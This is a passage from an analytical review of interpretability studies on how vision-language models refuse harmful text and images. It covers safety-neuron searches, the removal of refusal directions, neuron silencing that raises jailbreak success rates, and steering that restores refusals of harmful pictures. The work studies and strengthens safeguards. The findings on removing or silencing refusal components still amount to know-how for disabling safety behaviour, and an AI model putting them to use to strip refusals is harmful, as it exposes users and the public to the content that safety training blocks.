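Zheng's team also report that LLaVA has fewer safety heads when it is given an image, and that the number rose again after safety fine-tuning, as the refusal rate went from 41.92% to 81.28%. They conclude that adding vision to an aligned language model destroys some of its "shields". But their text-only model is LLaVA without an image, not Vicuna, so the counts with and without an image come from the same weights, and the difference can't be due to destroyed heads. With an image, a probe can detect the harm from fewer heads. This is roughly what would be expected if images only weakly reached the components that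 produce refusals, but moving the harmful content into the image also makes it harder to recognise, which could have the same effect.

### A search for safety neurons in ten models

The SB Intuitions study, *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, looked for much smaller components. A neuron here is a single number inside a layer, and each of the ten models, which range from 2 to 32 billion parameters, has about a million of them. The team searched in three steps:

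1. They trained classifiers to separate harmful requests that the model refused from harmless ones that it answered, and kept the 1,800 to 2,300 neurons that differed most.
2. They took up to 500 of these and set each in turn to its average value on harmless requests. Then they measured how much less likely the model became to open with a refusal.
3. They silenced the neurons that passed and searched again, twice, because other neurons can take over when the main ones are gone. In Qwen2.5-VL the three rounds found 76, 22 and 7.

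To pass the second step, a neuron needed a much larger effect than 300 control neurons. If $\overline{\Delta P}_n$ is the average fall in the probability of a refusal when neuron $n$ is reset, its score is

$$Z_n = \frac{\overline{\Delta P}_n - \mu_{\text{control}}}{\sigma_{\text{control}}},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and spread among the controls.

For the visual search, the team paired each of 2,417 harmful and 2,417 harmless pictures with the same neutral instruction to list the steps of the activity shown, so that only the pictures could explain any difference. They also searched one more type of component than they had for text, which should have turned up more neurons.

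It found hardly any. The table gives the counts and the change in refusals (in points) when the team removed all neurons of one kind together. These removal tests used pictures from a different collection, with the same neutral instruction.

| Model | Text neurons | Visual neurons | Harmful pictures, text neurons removed | Harmful pictures, visual neurons removed | Harmful text, text neurons removed |
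|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 105 | 1 | −24.5 | +6.8 | −72.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 48 | 4 | −26.3 | +24.0 | −87.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 92 | 3 | −14.5 | +7.0 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73 | 1 | −25.6 | +5.6 | −27.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100 | 9 | −32.7 | +1.5 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 130 | 8 | −9.2 | +5.3 | −40.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 82 | 5 | −13.6 | −2.1 | −43.1 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 77 | 9 | −24.3 | −6.9 | −48.9 |
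| Gemma-4-31B | 123 | 0 | −26.4 | – | −26.7 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 51 | 0 | +0.2 | – | −65.0 |

(The last column averages over eight conditions, seven of which include some image.)

The few visual neurons don't seem to detect harm in general. One neuron in Qwen2.5-VL accounted for 40 percentage points of the refusal rate on pictures like those used to find it, but for none on the new collection. More than 80% of the harmful pictures in the search came from a single dataset, so the neuron may respond to something specific to that dataset.

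### Text neurons and harmful pictures

Removing the *text* neurons gives the most direct evidence on the three possibilities. It lowered refusals of harmful pictures paired with harmless instructions by about 20 percentage points on average. Only GLM-4.1V showed no drop, and it had refused just 10.4% of the pictures before the removal. In the other nine models, at least some refusals of pictures depend on neurons that the team found using text alone. In these models, then, images do reach the components that refuse harmful text, and the mechanism for refusing pictures can't be wholly separate.

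After the removal, those nine models still made between 53% and 84% of their picture refusals. The remaining refusals don't necessarily come from a separate mechanism, because many refusals of harmful text also remained. Qwen3.5-9B still refused about 90% of harmful text without its 100 text neurons, so the search evidently doesn't find the whole text mechanism.

In two models, removing the neurons reduced refusals of pictures more than refusals of harmful text, even though the neurons were selected with text: Qwen3.5-9B (33 points against 8) and Qwen3-VL-8B (15 against 11). Pictures activating the refusal components only weakly would explain this. More refusals of pictures would then be barely above the threshold, so more of them would be lost even if removing the neurons reduced the signal by the same amount for pictures and text.

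The text neurons could also act at a late stage that every refusal passes through, whatever triggered it. The team compared judged refusals with a count of stock phrases and found that in some models, removing these neurons mostly changed the wording of refusals. Qwen3.5-9B, for instance, largely stopped using phrases such as "I cannot" in response to harmful text but still declined. Shared neurons of this sort would show that picture and text refusals share a late stage, but not that the model detects harm in the same way in both. The team also doesn't report how often the models refuse the neutral instruction with an ordinary photograph, so some of the lost refusals may have had nothing to do with harm.

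### What a failed search proves

The team describes visual safety as diffuse (not concentrated in a few neurons) rather than absent. If 10,000 neurons contributed equally to the push towards refusing a picture, resetting one would remove only 0.01% of that push, too little to distinguish from noise in any test, but resetting all of them would end the refusals. Testing neurons one at a time can therefore find a mechanism only if its neurons have large individual effects.

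In Gemma-4, the visual search did miss a set of neurons that mattered for refusing harmful pictures. The model refused more than 90% of the harmful pictures used in the search, yet no neuron passed the visual test. The search covered the model's 123 text neurons, and removing them together cut refusals of harmful pictures by 26 points.

GLM-4.1V's zero is even weaker evidence, because the model refused only 5.7% of the pictures in the search, which left hardly any refusals to trace to a component.

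The search found a handful of neurons that each strongly affect whether Gemma-4 refuses a text request, but it failed to find a comparable set for images. So there is probably no such small set for images, at least at the last token of the prompt, where the team took its measurements. The study didn't examine the image encoder, the projector, or how attention moves information from picture to text. The team also notes that it can't separate the complexity of visual *safety* from the complexity of vision in general. A forged banknote and a beaten dog look very different, so any category that includes both may take many neurons to represent.

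### Five directions against fifty

A signal that is spread over thousands of neurons can still lie along a single direction, so the team also searched for directions. At one layer of each model, they found the $k$ directions $v_1,\dots,v_k$ that best separated harmful from harmless inputs and removed them from the hidden state:

$$h' = h - \sum_{i=1}^{k}(h\cdot v_i)\,v_i.$$

They report that text safety depends on about 5 directions and visual safety on at least 50. The table shows the evidence for this, comparing the changes in Qwen2.5-VL's refusal rate after removing these directions with the changes after removing the same number of random directions.

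| Directions removed | Text (points) | Random, text | Visual (points) | Random, visual | Visual minus random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −30 | −5 | −25 |
| 5 | −5 | −1 | −33 | −11 | −22 |
| 50 | −6 | −3 | −53 | −25 | −28 |
| 100 | −7 | −3 | −43 | −16 | −27 |

The last column supports the claim only weakly. Removing one visual direction lowers refusals by 25 points more than removing a random one, and removing fifty widens that gap by only 3 points. Most of the further drop in refusals between 1 and 50 directions also occurs with random directions, presumably because removing so many damages the model's handling of images.

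The text result is weak for a different reason. Five directions account for nearly all of the effect, but the effect is only 7 points. In text models, suppressing a single well-chosen refusal direction removes most refusals, so these five probably don't include the most important one.

In the other three models with visual results, refusals of pictures fell by another 9 to 35 points as the number of directions rose from 5 to 50, but the team gives no random comparison for these models. The neuron counts are much better evidence that text and visual safety are organised differently.

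### Models trained on images from the start

Adding vision to a finished text model can't be the only cause of this difference, because models trained on both text and images from the start also show it. The team classifies four of its ten models as natively multimodal: the two versions of Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4 and GLM-4.1V. These four have 51 to 130 text neurons and 0 to 9 visual neurons, similar to the counts in the six adapted models.

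The four models provide only about two independent cases, because GLM-4.1V's visual count is uninformative and the two versions of Qwen3.5-9B are closely related. The label "natively multimodal" is also the team's own, and the analysis of visual directions covers only adapted models.

The similarity may come from the safety training. A developer can train a model on images from the start and still use mostly text examples to teach it to refuse. The study didn't examine the models' safety training data, so it can't show whether this happened.

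### Larger sets of shared neurons

Two studies led from Nanjing University of Science and Technology appear to reach the opposite result. In *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*, Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-VL-8B, one of the models in the SB Intuitions study. In every layer, they selected the 3% of neurons that contributed most on harmful inputs, then excluded any that were also in the top 3% on harmless inputs.

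Yu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *SafeNexus*, did the same separately for text, images and audio in models that accept all three. They kept the overlap,

$$U = B_{\text{text}}\cap B_{\text{image}}\cap B_{\text{audio}},$$

where each $B$ is the set of safety neurons for one kind of input. Both teams then silenced the neurons and measured the attack success rate on Lingua-SafetyBench.

| Model and neurons silenced | Original ASR (%) | Random neurons silenced | Safety neurons silenced |
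|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, harm mainly in text | 19.6 | 20.7 | 58.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, harm mainly in image | 30.7 | 26.1 | 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, shared neurons | 29.7 | 30.7 | 52.1 |
| VITA-1.5, shared neurons | 33.7 | 34.5 | 50.5 |

General ability barely changed in any of these tests. So Qwen3-VL-8B does have neurons that matter for harmful images, even though the three that the SB Intuitions search found there had almost no effect on new pictures.

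I think the two results are compatible, because the Nanjing sets are far larger. Before the subtraction, 3% of Qwen3-VL-8B's neurons is about 13,000, and the team never tested them individually. Silencing a large set reveals a mechanism spread across many neurons, which single-neuron tests miss.

The looser selection may include neurons that respond to weapons or drugs as topics, because the harmless inputs were ordinary benchmark questions. Many of the images in Lingua-SafetyBench also contain writing, which the model may handle much as it handles a text prompt.

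### Strengthening the response to pictures

If images only weakly activate the text components that produce refusals, strengthening those components' response should also restore refusals, mainly for harmful pictures. Yu and colleagues tripled the activity of their shared neurons while the models ran. On harmful requests with an image, the attack success rate fell from 51.2% to 12.2% in Qwen2.5-Omni, from 46.0% to 17.0% in VITA-1.5 and from 59.4% to 29.4% in MiniCPM-o. They checked for needless refusals only with harmless text, where Qwen2.5-Omni's rate rose from 41.3% to 42.0%. Its accuracy on a general test with images and sound didn't fall, so it can't have started refusing harmless pictures on a large scale.

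D'Incà and colleagues measured refusals of harmless pictures directly. They computed a refusal direction $\hat d$ from text instructions alone. Because images of every kind shift the hidden state, they also computed $\mu_{\text{colour}}$, the average state for randomly coloured images, and used it as the zero point. Their method then amounts to a switch:

$$\bar h = \begin{cases} h + r\,\hat d & \text{if } (h-\mu_{\text{colour}})\cdot \hat d > 0,\\ h & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

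The length of the push, $r$, is the distance to the nearer of two averages, one for refused text and one for answered text. The procedure uses no harmful images. The team asked five models to caption 5,000 pairs of safe and unsafe images. The table gives refusal rates in percent.

| Model | Unsafe images, original | Unsafe images, steered | Safe images, steered | Safe images, steered without the colour correction |
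|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 | 43.3 | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2 | 68.1 | 7.3 | 99.2 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 11.2 | 70.4 | 10.3 | 63.9 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2 | 78.5 | 2.2 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9 | 51.1 | 0.6 | 5.3 |

Without steering, the models refused at most 0.5% of the safe images. The steering push doesn't depend on how far an input lies beyond zero, so most of the selectivity must come from which side of zero it lies on. A direction learned from text therefore carries information about whether an image is harmful, which is hard to reconcile with the view that images don't reach the components that produce refusals.

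Captioning is a weak test of safety, since describing a violent photograph isn't the same as helping with violence. But refusals also rose when the team paired HADES images with a neutral instruction to explain the activity shown, from 62.0% to 98.3% in Qwen3-VL and from 17.9% to 59.2% in Gemma 3. However, the images contain written cues, and there is no matching set of harmless images with the same instruction.

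The side effects of steering vary a lot between models. Steered InternVL3.5 refused one safe image in ten. Steered Qwen3.5 refused almost no safe images, but its score on the college-level test MMMU fell from 50.8% to 38.2%. The team calls this modest over-refusal, though the model lost about a quarter of its original score.

Without the colour correction, Molmo2 refused nearly everything. D'Incà's team found that both safe and unsafe images already lie well towards refusal along the text direction, yet the models answer. *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that the shift caused by adding an image overlaps with the text refusal direction. Their cosine similarity had the same sign in all 15 cases tested and averaged 0.35, whereas unrelated directions would score about 0.

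If images of any kind raise the response and the model still answers, a fixed threshold $\theta$ along this one direction can't fully explain refusal. Either the threshold is higher for image inputs, or the model relies on something other than this direction. The Wuhan team had to estimate its refusal boundary separately for image inputs, which is consistent with a threshold that depends on the type of input. "Too weakly" would then mean that harmful images raise the response too little compared with other images.

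*Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) directly measured the text refusal direction in Qwen3-VL-32B and found it most active for harmful text and moderately active for harmful images. This is consistent with images only weakly reaching the components that produce refusals. *Where Is Rank-1 DiM Refusal Intervenable in Multimodal LM Derivatives?* (Han, Choi and Takahashi, 2026) found that the control over refusal it tested lies in the text decoder, but does not rule out refusal elsewhere.

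Steering can only strengthen refusals that the backbone learned. LLaVA-1.5-13B refused 33 of the 100 harmful text instructions that D'Incà's team used to find the steering direction. Steering with that direction raised its refusals from near zero by 28 points on the unsafe images and 32 points on HADES. The steered model thus refused harmful pictures about as often as the original model had refused harmful text, though the prompts differ and the match may be a coincidence.
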